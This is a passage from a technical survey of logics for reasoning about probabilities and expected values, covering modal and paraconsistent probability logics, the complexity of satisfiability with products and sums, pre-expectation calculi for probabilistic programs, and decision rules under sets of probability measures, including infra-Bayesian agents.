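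Satisfiability is equally hard for both kinds of logic. Flaminio and colleagues state that it is NP-complete for the logic with △ and rational constants. They also state that deciding whether premises entail a conclusion is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer has a short certificate.

Advocates of the many-valued logic say that its syntax and axioms are simpler. Baldi and colleagues describe the linear-inequality logic as having infinitely many operators, since each pattern of coefficients acts as a separate operator, while the many-valued logic needs only Pr. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) adds that the two-layered design gives a uniform way to prove completeness, and that methods for deciding the outer logic carry over to the whole logic. The many-valued logic can also express imprecise comparisons. The formula Pr(p) → Pr(q) means "p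 is not much more likely than q", and in the parcel example it has degree 1/2.

The linear-inequality logic has the advantage that its formulas can be read literally. It can state an expected value of 5/3 directly, while the many-valued logic has to rescale it. The many-valued reading of "probable" is also debatable. In ordinary speech, "heads is probable" is hardly half true of a coin toss, and a statement with probability 0.95 is probable without reservation. If the degree of truth were instead a nonlinear function of the probability, ⊕ would no longer add probabilities. The translations make this objection less serious, since they show that the formulas are correct as arithmetic however we interpret "probable".

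### Boxes and lower expectations

If each model has only one measure, Pr cannot express what a household with a set of measures knows. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, give every world its own probability measure and add the operators of modal logic. Some worlds are accessible from others, either because an agent cannot rule them out or because an action may lead to them. The degree of □A is the infimum of the degrees of A over the accessible worlds, and the degree of ◇A is the supremum.

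Their example is a robot that fetches an item from a warehouse. Let c be "the robot brings the correct item", which has probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Let □ refer to flipping the light switch. Then Pr(c) → □Pr(c) means that flipping the switch does not lower the chance of success by much. If the light is off, flipping the switch raises the chance, so the formula has degree 1. If the light is on, the formula has degree 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4.

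Suppose instead that □ refers to an agent who does not know whether the light is on. Both worlds are accessible, so □Pr(c) has degree 0.2, the lower probability of c, and ◇Pr(c) has degree 0.8, the upper probability. The degree of □Pr(c) ↔ ◇Pr(c) is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár use this formula to measure how certain the agent is about the probability, and an implication between two such formulas compares how certain two agents are.

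In this language the order of box and sum matters. The formula □(Pr(c) ⊕ Pr(¬c)) has degree 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each world. But □Pr(c) ⊕ □Pr(¬c) has degree 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the first minimum comes from the dark warehouse and the second from the lit one. The box must therefore come before the sum to give a lower expectation.

This is the difference between the sets P1 and P2, which agree on the lower probability of every event. We can take a world with three accessible worlds, whose measures are the three members of P1, and compare half the expected number of parcels computed both ways.

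| Formula | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| □((½ • Pr(p)) ⊕ (½ • Pr(q))) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (½ • □Pr(p)) ⊕ (½ • □Pr(q)) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Only the formula with the box outside distinguishes the two sets. The rescaling of gambles described above also works inside the box, so the modal language can express the lower expectation of every propositional gamble by combining □ and Pr, without a special operator for lower expectation.

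Nested boxes make reasoning harder. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár prove that deciding whether finitely many premises entail a conclusion is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and it contains both NP and coNP. The corresponding problem is coNP-complete for Halpern and Pucella's logic of upper probabilities, which uses one fixed set of measures throughout a structure.

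The result for the full language, with multiplication and division of degrees, covers only models in which each world has finitely many accessible worlds for each action or agent. Without this condition, the infimum or supremum of a formula's degrees over the accessible worlds may not be its degree at any of them. For example, △◇Pr(p) → ◇△Pr(p) means that if the supremum of the accessible probabilities of p is 1, then p has probability 1 in some accessible world. The formula is valid in every finite model, but it fails if the accessible probabilities are the infinite sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on.

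Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár also prove PSPACE-completeness for models of any kind if the formulas may use rational constants but not multiplication or division. This restriction excludes △ too, which the full language defines using division. Lower expectations can still be expressed, because auxiliary propositions can represent the halved values, with a box in front of the conditions on them.

Their decision procedure explores one chain of accessible worlds at a time and erases what it has finished, so it never stores the whole model. The number of nested boxes limits the length of a chain. At each world, if a formula contains r probabilities, the procedure guesses r + 1 truth assignments over which to distribute probability, as in the small-model argument for a single measure. It then checks in polynomial space whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

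Nesting the expectation operator seems to make reasoning computationally harder. Wild and colleagues, in *Non-Expansive Quantitative Coalgebraic Logic*, discuss a logic of systems that move at random from state to state, where "probably A" is the expected truth value of A in the next state and A may itself contain "probably". The best known upper bound for this logic is exponential space. If "probably" is replaced by "generally", which uses a Sugeno integral instead of the expected value, the logic is decidable in polynomial space, provided that sums are allowed only with constants. For example, if one and two parcels are equally likely, and "many parcels arrive" has degree 1/2 for one parcel and 1 for two, then "probably many parcels arrive" has degree 3/4, while "generally many parcels arrive" has degree 1/2.

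### Actions and knowledge inside an event

In the 2025 logic, boxes can stand in front of Pr but not inside it. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2026), in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, allow both. Their logic has a knowledge operator and a Pr for each agent, and an operator for each action. In one of their examples, a bidding program A decides whether to bid high for an item based on how likely A thinks it is that its rival B knows the item is rare. The formula △(0.7 → Pr_A(K_B *rare*)) means that this probability is at least 0.7. Without △, the formula means only that the probability is not much below 0.7, and it is true to degree 0.8 if the probability is 0.5.

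A box inside Pr also solves the problem of expressing belief functions, which Hájek and colleagues left open. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár credit Godo and colleagues (2003) with expressing a belief function as Pr(□φ), the probability that φ holds in all accessible worlds. A box outside Pr gives a lower probability instead. The neighbour's report that two parcels arrived implies p with probability 1/2 and q with probability 1/4, so these are the degrees of Pr(□p) and Pr(□q). The formula (½ • Pr(□p)) ⊕ (½ • Pr(□q)) has degree 3/8, half the expected belief of 3/4.

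The larger language remains PSPACE-complete under the same conditions as before. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár also find two kinds of rule for which satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, in models of any kind. The first kind allows only box-like operators in front of Pr, and the second allows mainly diamond-like ones. The first can express "action a cannot raise the probability that A knows p by much", but not the corresponding statement about lowering a probability. Neither can express precise statements with △.

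Fagin and Halpern's (1994) logic of knowledge and probability allows probabilities of statements about probabilities, such as "B thinks it unlikely that A knows that A's chance of winning is at least 2/3", which the 2026 language rules out. But each of its inequalities concerns one agent, so unlike the 2026 language, it cannot state that A and B consider an event equally likely without saying how likely.

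### Contradictory information

All these logics assume that the evidence is consistent. If the shop's app reports a delivery and the courier's log shows that there was none, every statement follows from the two reports in classical logic. Belnap–Dunn logic avoids this by using four truth values, so that a statement may be marked only true, only false, both or neither. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) explains these values in terms of a computer that receives information from unreliable sources.

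A probability over this logic is divided among four cases for each statement. Suppose the household gives probability 0.5 to the case that its sources only support an arrival, 0.1 that they only deny it, 0.3 that they do both and 0.1 that they do neither. The support for p is then 0.8 and the support for ¬p is 0.4, which add up to more than 1. Additivity still holds in the form of inclusion-exclusion, so p∨¬p has support 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. A classical belief function can represent sources that are silent about p, but not sources that both support and deny it.

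*Belief based on inconsistent information* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2020) combined these probabilities with a many-valued outer layer to describe beliefs based on several conflicting sources. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) added belief and plausibility functions, using linear inequalities in one version and an extended Łukasiewicz logic in another. The classical rule that the plausibility of p is 1 minus the belief in ¬p fails here, since with the household's numbers it would give p a plausibility of 0.6, below its support of 0.8. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* studies four such logics, two for probabilities and two for belief and plausibility.

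Borja Macías and colleagues extend the four values to six by adding an operator that marks information about a statement as reliable. If the household has counted the parcels on its own doorstep, it can mark its information about p as reliable with probability 1. The supports for p and ¬p then add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do, while statements that rest on the app and the log may still conflict.

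## Languages with conditioning, products, sums and programs

Linear expectation formulas can contain sums and integer multiples of expected values, but not products of expected values. This excludes some common statistics, such as the variance, but fewer than one might think.

### Squares and variances

The square of the number of parcels that arrive is 0 if none arrives, 1 if one does and 4 if two do. The gamble p+3q has the same values, so e(p+3q) is the expected square, or second moment, of the number of parcels. It equals 3/2 when w1, w2 and w3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. We can square any propositional gamble in this way, because the product of the indicators of two propositions is the indicator of their conjunction. The square of a sum of a hundred propositions has 5,050 terms, so the formula is longer but still manageable.

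The variance measures how far a quantity tends to fall from its expected value. It equals the second moment minus the square of the expected value, which is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2 here. No linear formula is equivalent to "the variance is at least 1/2". To see why, let a and b be the probabilities of w1 and w2. The statement is then

a + 4b − (a + 2b)² ≥ 1/2

and the points (a, b) where the two sides are equal form part of a parabola. As with the translations for belief functions, a linear formula can change its truth value only on the boundaries of its inequalities, and finitely many straight lines cannot cover a stretch of a parabola.

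Linear formulas can partly substitute for a bound on the variance. If the household also states that the expected number is 1, the variance is e(p+3q) − 1, which is linear. If it does not know the expected number, it can use the fact that the variance is at most the expected squared distance from any fixed number. The squared distance from 1 is the gamble q+¬p, so 2e(q+¬p) ≤ 1 guarantees a variance of at most 1/2. The converse fails, because if two parcels are certain to arrive, the variance is 0 but the formula is false.

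Linear formulas with integer coefficients also cannot specify irrational numbers. The variance of the indicator of p is x − x², where x is the probability of p. A linear formula can express that this variance is at least 3/16, which holds exactly when x is between 1/4 and 3/4, but not that it is at least 1/8, which holds exactly when x is between (2−√2)/4 and (2+√2)/4. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021) give a similar example in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, where A∧B has probability 1/2 and the probability of A given B equals the probability of B. The square of the probability of B is then 1/2, so B has probability 1/√2. Every satisfiable linear formula, by contrast, is true in some structure where all the probabilities are rational.

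### Conditional expectations

The expected value of X given φ is e(X·φ)/e(φ), where X·φ is the gamble that equals X where φ is true and 0 elsewhere. If φ has positive probability, we can multiply out the denominator as we did for conditional probabilities, so "the expected value of X given φ is at least c" becomes e((X−c)·φ) ≥ 0. For example, let X be the number of parcels, φ the proposition p, and c = 3/2. The gamble (X−c)·φ is −1/2 at w1, 1/2 at w2 and 0 at w3. Doubling it gives 2q − p, so the formula is e(2q−p) ≥ 0. This is false, since e(2q−p) = 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, and the expected number of parcels given p is 4/3, which is less than 3/2.

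This formula, too, is true if p has probability zero. In that case, Mossé and colleagues give every conditional probability the value 1, and others leave conditional probabilities undefined. Adding the formula e(p) > 0 excludes this case.

Two conditional expectations with the same condition are also easy to compare, since the denominators cancel. "Given rain, X is worth at least as much as Y" becomes e((X−Y)·r) ≥ 0, where r means that it rains. With different conditions, the denominators don't cancel. If X is the number of parcels, "rain does not lower the expected number" becomes

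e(X·r)·e(¬r) ≥ e(X·¬r)·e(r)

which multiplies expected values together. Independence also needs a product, except when one of the probabilities is a known constant. If rain has probability 1/4, independence is the linear equation 4ℓ(p∧r) = ℓ(p).

Linear formulas can distinguish probability measures that comparisons of conditional probabilities cannot. Mossé and colleagues describe two measures on three exclusive events, one with probabilities 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 and the other with 0.12, 0.19 and 0.69. The two agree on every comparison between conditional probabilities, but only the first satisfies the linear statement "the second event has probability at least 1/5".

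### The generalised Bayes rule

With a set of measures, the natural conditional value of X is its lowest expected value given φ under any measure in the set. Dividing lower expectations does not give this value. For the set P1, e(p+q) is 2/3 and e(p) is 1/3, so the quotient is 2. But the expected number of parcels given p is 5/3 under μ1, 2 under μ2 and 1 under μ3, so the lowest value is 1. The two differ because the denominator comes from μ2 alone, while the lowest conditional value comes from μ3, which makes p twice as likely as μ2 does.

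Walley's 1991 book gives the correct method, the generalised Bayes rule. It defines the lower expectation of X given φ as the number c that solves

e((X−c)·φ) = 0

provided that the lower probability of φ is positive. The rule follows from a short calculation. Under any measure μ, the expected value of (X−c)·φ is the probability of φ times the difference between the expected value of X given φ and c. It is therefore non-negative under every measure exactly when c is at most every conditional expected value. As c rises by some amount, e((X−c)·φ) falls by at least that amount times the lower probability of φ, so it passes through zero exactly once.

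For P1, the gamble (X−c)·p has expected values 5/3 − c, 2/3 − c/3 and 2/3 − 2c/3 under the three measures. The smallest is zero when c = 1, as it should be. As a bet, (X−c)·φ means buying X at price c, with the purchase called off if φ is false. The conditional lower expectation is therefore the highest price at which the household would agree to such a purchase.

The rule also gives the earlier lower bound of 1/3 for the neighbour's report, after the household learns that the number of parcels was not one. The masses were 1/4 on {w2}, 1/4 on {w1,w2} and 1/2 on all three worlds, and X is the indicator of q. The gamble (X−c)·φ is 0 at w1, 1−c at w2 and −c at w3. Multiplying its minimum on each set by that set's mass and adding the results gives (1−c)/4 + 0 − c/2, which is zero when c = 1/3.

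Comparing a conditional lower expectation with a constant needs only a linear formula, the same one as for a single measure. Satisfiability remains NP-complete in both cases.

### What products cost

Fagin and colleagues considered a likelihood language with products in 1990, and proved that its satisfiability problem is decidable in polynomial space (PSPACE). Mossé and colleagues later proved that the problem is complete for the class ∃R. This class is based on the existential theory of the reals, the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy S", where S combines polynomial equations and inequalities. An example is "there is an x > 1 with x² − x − 1 = 0", which is true because the golden ratio is a solution. A problem is in ∃R if we can translate it in polynomial time into the question whether a statement of this form is true. The class contains NP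 and lies inside PSPACE, but nobody has shown that it differs from either.

With products, the problem no longer seems to be in NP, because the certificates become too long. A few worlds are still enough, but their probabilities may be irrational or be fractions with very many digits. For instance, if ℓ(p₁) = 1/2 and each further proposition has the square of the previous one's probability, the eleventh has probability 1/2¹⁰²⁴, and the probability of the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ binary digits to write out.

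To show that the problem is in ∃R, we guess a small set of worlds that have positive probability, as for linear formulas, but leave their probabilities as unknowns. Replacing each likelihood term with a sum of these unknowns gives a system of polynomial inequalities of manageable size.

The reduction in the other direction starts from a known ∃R-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a list of equations of the forms xᵢ + xⱼ = xₖ and xᵢ·xⱼ = 1 has a solution with all n variables between 1/2 and 2.

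1. Represent each variable xᵢ by a new event dᵢ with probability xᵢ/2n. These probabilities lie between 1/4n and 1/n.
2. Replace xᵢ·xⱼ = 1 with the statements that dᵢ and dⱼ are independent and that both happen with probability 1/4n².
3. For sums, introduce a copy of each event with the same probability, and make the copies mutually exclusive. There is room for them, because n events with probability at most 1/n add up to at most 1. Then replace xᵢ + xⱼ = xₖ with the statement that the probability of "copy i or copy j" equals that of dₖ.
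4. Express a constant such as 1/4n² as the probability of one of 4n² equally likely events, exactly one of which must happen.

The resulting formula only compares probabilities and conditional probabilities, without addition or multiplication, so even a language restricted to such comparisons is ∃R-hard. Mossé and colleagues add that the same holds for simple independence statements about pairs of variables. Reasoning about a household's parcels is as easy in the linear logic as in propositional logic, but it probably becomes harder once the language can also state which deliveries are independent.

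Some statistics need more than products, such as entropy, which involves logarithms. When Mossé and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether the theory of the reals with exponentials is decidable. They point out that a decision method for its existential part would settle the question.

### What a summation sign costs

Suppose there are n households, and pᵢ means that household i receives something. Write pᵢ=x for the event that pᵢ has truth value x, where x is 0 or 1. The statement that all n deliveries are independent is

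Σ (ℓ(p₁=x₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ=xₙ) − ℓ(p₁=x₁)·…·ℓ(pₙ=xₙ))² = 0

where each of x₁, …, xₙ runs over 0 and 1. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. The formula fits on one line, but it stands for 2ⁿ squares, more than a billion when n is thirty. Without a summation sign, we would have to write them all out.

Such formulas no longer have small models. If we add that each household receives something with probability 1/2, all 2ⁿ atoms must have probability 1/2ⁿ, so every structure that satisfies the formulas has at least 2ⁿ worlds. We can't guess such a structure, or write down one unknown for each world, in polynomial time.

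van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz (2023), in *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*, defined a new class for this case, succ-∃R, where "succ" stands for "succinct". The question is again whether a statement in the existential theory of the reals is true, but the input is a Boolean circuit that describes the statement piece by piece. If we view the statement as a tree, with its equations near the top and its variables and constants at the bottom, the circuit takes the number of a node and outputs the node's label, parent and children. A circuit with N input bits can describe a tree with 2ᴺ nodes. Circuits give a similar exponential version of NP. If a circuit describes a propositional formula, deciding whether the formula is satisfiable is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates a computer can check in exponential time. The class succ-∃R contains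 NEXP and lies inside EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

Van der Zander and colleagues prove that satisfiability is succ-∃R-complete for the language with products and sums. To prove hardness, they construct a short formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given system of exponentially many equations has a solution. The equations, such as xᵢ + xⱼ = xₖ and xᵢ·xⱼ = xₖ, are in 2ᴺ variables between −1/8 and 1/8, and circuits specify which variables occur in each equation.

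1. Store the variables in conditional probabilities. Take a proposition s and N further propositions. These N propositions have 2ᴺ combinations of truth values, and the probability of s given each combination can be any number from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by 1/4 and subtracting 1/8 gives a number in the required range. So N+1 propositions hold 2ᴺ real numbers.
2. Combine the equations into one by adding up the squares of their errors and requiring the total to be 0. The summation sign makes this short.
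3. Look up the variables. The formula must work out which variables occur in the equation with a given number, so it imitates the circuits with arithmetic. Bits become probabilities of 0 or 1, "and" becomes multiplication, and "not" becomes subtraction from 1. A further sum over all the variables then picks out the right one.

Bläser and colleagues later showed that the problem is just as hard without explicit conditional probabilities. They also proved that ∃R and succ-∃R are different classes. Therefore, no polynomial-time procedure can turn formulas with products and sums into formulas with products alone while preserving satisfiability. Since succ-∃R contains NEXP, satisfiability for formulas with products and sums has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

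A summation sign is easier to handle without products, but it can still be used to count truth assignments. Consider the sum of ℓ(p=x ∨ q=y) over the four pairs of truth values for x and y. In any world, exactly one pair makes both p=x and q=y false, so the sum is 3 under every probability measure. This is the number of truth assignments that satisfy "A or B", and a single sum can count the satisfying assignments of any propositional formula in the same way. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) proves that satisfiability for the language with sums but no products is complete for NP^PP. This is the class of problems whose certificates can be checked in polynomial time by an algorithm that can find out, in a single step, whether most truth assignments satisfy a given propositional formula.

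The papers also study causal languages, which follow Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Besides plain probabilities, these languages have terms for the probability of an outcome if someone intervenes ("two parcels arrive if the household pays for express delivery"). At a higher level, they have terms for counterfactuals ("two parcels would have arrived if the household had paid, given that it didn't and none came"). The table lists the complexity class for which satisfiability is complete in each case.

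| Arithmetic | Probabilities | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NP | NP | NP |
| With products | ∃R | ∃R | ∃R |
| Linear, with summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| With products and summation sign | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

The type of causal statement affects the complexity only in the third row, although causal languages can express much more than purely probabilistic ones. It makes no difference in the first two rows because satisfiable formulas there have small models. Mossé and colleagues show that a satisfiable causal formula can be satisfied using only a few complete descriptions of what would happen under each intervention that the formula mentions. One can guess these descriptions, check them, and then treat them as ordinary events.

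### Restricted models

Bläser and colleagues restrict the models of the language with products and sums to those in which only polynomially many worlds have positive probability. This lowers the complexity from succ-∃R to a class they call ∃R^Σ, which lies inside PSPACE. The class allows exponentially long sums but only polynomially many unknowns, so most of the difficulty of succ-∃R comes from the number of unknown probabilities and not from the length of the sums.

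A restriction can also make the problem harder. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* considers inputs that include a graph showing which variables may directly influence which others. For linear formulas with a summation sign, fixing the graph makes satisfiability ∃R-hard, even when the formulas contain only plain probabilities. The graph encodes conditional independences, which impose equations between products that linear formulas can't express.

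Under standard assumptions, the method of Ganian and colleagues for linear inequalities whose graph is close to a tree does not extend to products. Their algorithm for inputs with few variables, each with few possible values, handles linear inequalities even with counterfactuals, but not products. Their methods can also handle summation signs nested up to a fixed depth, because one can then write out the sums.

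### Expected values of programs

A program that makes random choices has a distribution over final states, which can be too large to list. Calculi for such programs instead work out expected values from the program's text. The standard calculus generalises Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, the weakest conditions on the starting state that guarantee some result. It replaces the result with a gamble X on the final states, usually a non-negative one. The weakest pre-expectation wp[C](X) is another gamble, which gives for each starting state the expected value of X after program C has run. The table shows the main rules as Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026) state them in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*.

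| Program | Weakest pre-expectation of X |
|---|---|
| Set x to a | X with a in place of x |
| C₁, then C₂ | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](X)) |
| C₁ with probability r, otherwise C₂ | r·wp[C₁](X) + (1−r)·wp[C₂](X) |
| If b then C₁, else C₂ | wp[C₁](X) where b is true, wp[C₂](X) elsewhere |
| C₁ or C₂, unresolved | the smaller of wp[C₁](X) and wp[C₂](X) |
| Observe b | X where b is true, 0 elsewhere |
| While b, repeat C | the least Y that equals wp[C](Y) where b is true and X elsewhere |

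Because of the rule for two steps in a row, the calculation starts at the end of the program. For example, a program for the parcels might set n to 0, then set it to 1 with probability 3/4, and finally, if n is 1, set it to 2 with probability 1/3. Before the last step, the expected final value of n is 1/3·2 + 2/3·1 = 4/3 if n is 1, and n otherwise. Before the middle step, where n is 0, it is 3/4·4/3 + 1/4·0 = 1. So the expected number of parcels is 1, which we found without listing the final states.

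If the program ends by observing that something arrived (n ≥ 1), wp(n) stays at 1 and wp(1) becomes 3/4. Their quotient, 4/3, is the expected number given that something arrives, as before.

An unresolved choice is one that the program leaves open, without probabilities. Suppose the shop will either send exactly one parcel or toss a fair coin to decide between two and none. The pre-expectation, wp, is the smaller of the expected values under these two options. For the number of parcels, p+q, both expected values are 1, so wp is 1. For the indicator of p they are 1 and 1/2, so wp is 1/2. For q they are 0 and 1/2, so wp is 0. The values for p and q therefore add up to 1/2, which is less than the value for p+q.

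This is superadditivity, and it occurs because the minimum rule computes a lower expectation. A strategy for resolving the choices leaves only random choices in the program, and so gives one probability measure on the final states. At each unresolved choice, the rule takes the branch with the lower value. Since a strategy can choose separately in each situation it reaches, these minima give the lowest value over all strategies. If the program ends with probability 1 under every strategy, wp[C](X) is therefore the lower expectation of X over a set of probability measures, one for each strategy. Runs that never end contribute 0, as if they ended in an extra state where X is 0.

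If whoever makes the choices wants a high value, we take the maximum instead, which gives an upper expectation. Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026) study this case for several quantities in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*. In their example, a robot has to travel 5 units and starts with a time budget of 5. It can move 2 units at a time with a 30% risk of breaking down, or 1 unit with a 5% risk. The highest probability of arriving is 0.95³, or about 0.86, but the strategy that achieves it leaves 1.29 units of time on average. Always moving fast leaves 2.81 on average but succeeds with probability 0.49. No strategy achieves both maxima, so the two upper expectations don't determine which pairs of values are possible. Verscht and colleagues therefore also maximise weighted sums of the two quantities and choose randomly among the resulting strategies. Weighted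 sums of p and q distinguished the sets P1 and P2 in the same way.

### Loops

*Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) describes a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes one second and succeeds with probability 1/2. The expected time v satisfies v = 1 + v/2, because after one second there is an even chance of starting again. The expected time is 2 seconds, but infinity also solves the equation, which is one reason the rule for loops uses the least solution. For a loop that never ends and does nothing, every nonnegative number is a solution, and the least one, 0, is correct because the program never delivers a payoff.

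Adding a cache to the server takes half a second at the start but raises the chance of success to 2/3. The expected time is then 1/2 + 3/2, again 2 seconds, but the variance falls from 2 to 3/4. We can't put a variance into wp as a gamble, but we can calculate the second moments, 6 and 4.75, and subtract the squared mean, 4, from each. Adding up the time only when the program ends would give 0 for a loop that never ends, so Schröer and Katoen add each second as it passes. For the second moment they add the increase in the square of the time, which is 2t+1 in the second after time t.

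Loops also make the calculus undecidable if variables can hold arbitrarily large numbers. If X is the constant gamble 1, then wp[C](X) is the probability that C halts. For a program without random choices, this probability is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide which for all programs. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide whether a program with random choices halts with probability 1. Without loops, the rules always finish after finitely many steps.

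A calculus for such programs can still be *relatively* complete, a standard that goes back to Stephen Cook. A relatively complete system can prove every true statement about programs, given the true statements about the underlying functions and numbers. This requires a language for gambles that can express wp[C](X) for every gamble X it can express and every program C, including programs with loops. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) constructs such a language. To check that the expected value of f after C is at least g, it is enough to write down wp[C](f) and prove that g ≤ wp[C](f).

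Halpern and Pucella's systems similarly leave reasoning about inequalities to a separate axiom, Ineq. But a computer can decide whether a linear formula is valid, so their systems are complete without qualification. For programs, deciding the remaining inequality can be as hard as the halting problem, and the result of Batz and colleagues shows that this difficulty does not come from the rules for programs.

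In practice, people prove bounds on loops with invariants. Suppose a gamble I is at least X wherever the loop stops, and at least wp[C](I) wherever it continues. Then I is an upper bound on the loop's expected value, because the least solution is never above such a gamble. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) uses this method for programs that choose actions using probabilities they compute. One program treats a patient who is initially ill with probability 0.9. Each dose cures the illness with probability 0.25, and a test after each dose is right 95% of the time. The program updates its probability of illness after each test and discharges the patient once that probability is no higher than a threshold. An invariant shows that the overall probability of discharging a sick patient doesn't exceed the threshold, although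 treatment may go on indefinitely.

Automatic verifiers also have to handle very large expressions. In one example from Basgöze and colleagues, a program goes through a list of N numbers and, for each positive one, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to set x to 0. The expected final value of x is its starting value halved once for every positive number. Existing tools write this as 2ᴺ cases, one for each pattern of positive and non-positive entries. Basgöze and colleagues instead use decision diagrams, which merge cases with the same continuation. Only the number of positive entries matters, so the diagram grows with the square of N. Their verifier also calls a solver to remove branches whose conditions contradict each other, which in another example reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

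The new verifier handled a network protocol with 25 participants, up from a previous limit of 5, and programs on lists with hundreds of entries, up from 5. It was also much faster than Caesar, one of the best existing tools, on many benchmarks.

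## Expected values inside a decision-making agent

Halpern and Pucella expect their logic to be useful for reasoning about decisions. An agent rarely knows every relevant probability, but a few constraints can settle a particular choice. Suppose the household knows only that the expected number of parcels is at least 3/2. It can choose between a certain payment of 1 and the bet 3q − ¬p, which wins 3 if two parcels arrive and loses 1 if none does. The bet equals 3(p+q) − 2p − 1 at every world. Since the expected value of p is at most 1, the bet's expected value is at least 9/2 − 2 − 1 = 3/2, so the household should take the bet.

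In the expectation language, this means that the formula

(2e(p+q) ≥ 3) ⇒ (e(3q − ¬p) > 1)

is valid. It holds under a single measure and also, by E5, E6 and E7, under a set of measures. If the premises do not settle the choice, a satisfiability test can produce a structure in which they hold but the bet is no better than the payment, which tells the household what it would still have to rule out. For instance, if the household knows only that the expected number is at least 1, it may be certain that exactly one parcel comes, and then the bet is worth 0.

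### Two formulas for "X is better than Y"

Let X and Y be the payoffs of two actions. An agent could prefer X if e(X) > e(Y) (the worst-case rule) or if e(X−Y) > 0 (the difference rule). The two rules are equivalent under a single probability measure, because e(X−Y) = e(X) − e(Y).

When uncertainty is represented by a set of probability measures, the worst-case rule and the difference rule can give different preferences. The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected value of X, written e(X), with the lowest expected value of Y, which may come from a different measure. The difference rule requires the expected value of X to exceed that of Y by some margin under every measure. Since X = Y + (X−Y), superadditivity gives e(X) ≥ e(Y) + e(X−Y). So an agent that prefers X by the difference rule also prefers it by the worst-case rule, but the converse fails.

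*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a test case that distinguishes the rules. A player can pull one of two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every pull in a way the player cannot learn. Let a mean "arm 1 pays" and b mean "arm 2 pays".

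| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Highest expected payoff | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Lowest expected advantage over the other arm | −0.5 | −0.3 |

By the worst-case rule, the player pulls arm 2, because e(b) = 0.4 is more than e(a) = 0.3. The difference rule favours neither arm. Arm 1 may pay with probability 0.7 while arm 2 pays with probability 0.4, so e(b−a) = −0.3, and e(a−b) = −0.5 for a similar reason.

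The last row of the table assumes that the two probabilities can vary independently. Suppose instead that one hidden dial controls both machines, so that arm 2's probability of paying is always 0.1 higher than arm 1's. The first two rows stay the same, but e(b−a) is now 0.1, so the player pulls arm 2 by the difference rule. As with the sets P1 and P2, the bounds on the individual arms do not determine how the arms compare.

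The difference rule often leaves the agent without a preference, so the agent needs another way to choose. The worst-case rule always ranks two actions, possibly as equal, but the ranking can change when the agent adds the same gamble to both. In the marble example, adding a bet on yellow to both options reverses a cautious person's preference for red over blue. The difference rule cannot produce such a reversal, because (X+Z) − (Y+Z) = X − Y.

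Under a possibility measure, e is an upper expectation, and the implication runs the other way. The formula e(X) > e(Y) compares best cases, and it implies e(X−Y) > 0. The second formula now requires only that X be better than Y under some compatible measure, so it can rank X and Y each above the other. A cautious agent has to write the two rules as −e(−X) > −e(−Y) and −e(Y−X) > 0.

The language can also express comparisons of regret, the difference between the expected payoff of the best action and that of the agent's action. With independent arms, the worst regret from pulling arm 2 is −e(b−a) = 0.3 per pull, and from arm 1 it is 0.5. Here the comparison e(b−a) > e(a−b) gives the same choice as the worst-case rule, but the two can differ. Suppose one machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and the alternative is a certain payment of 0.35. The worst-case rule selects the certain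 payment, although its worst regret is 0.55 and the machine's is 0.05.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision, for agents whose environment is more complex than any of their hypotheses. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the problem with a world consisting of an endless sequence of bits. An agent may have noticed that every even-numbered bit is 0 but know nothing about the odd-numbered ones. Any single probability measure assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, and if those bits follow a pattern that the agent cannot compute, every measure it can work with may be wrong. The agent can instead use the set of all measures under which the even bits are 0, which places no constraint on the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over convex sets like this one, rather than over single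 measures as a Bayesian agent does.

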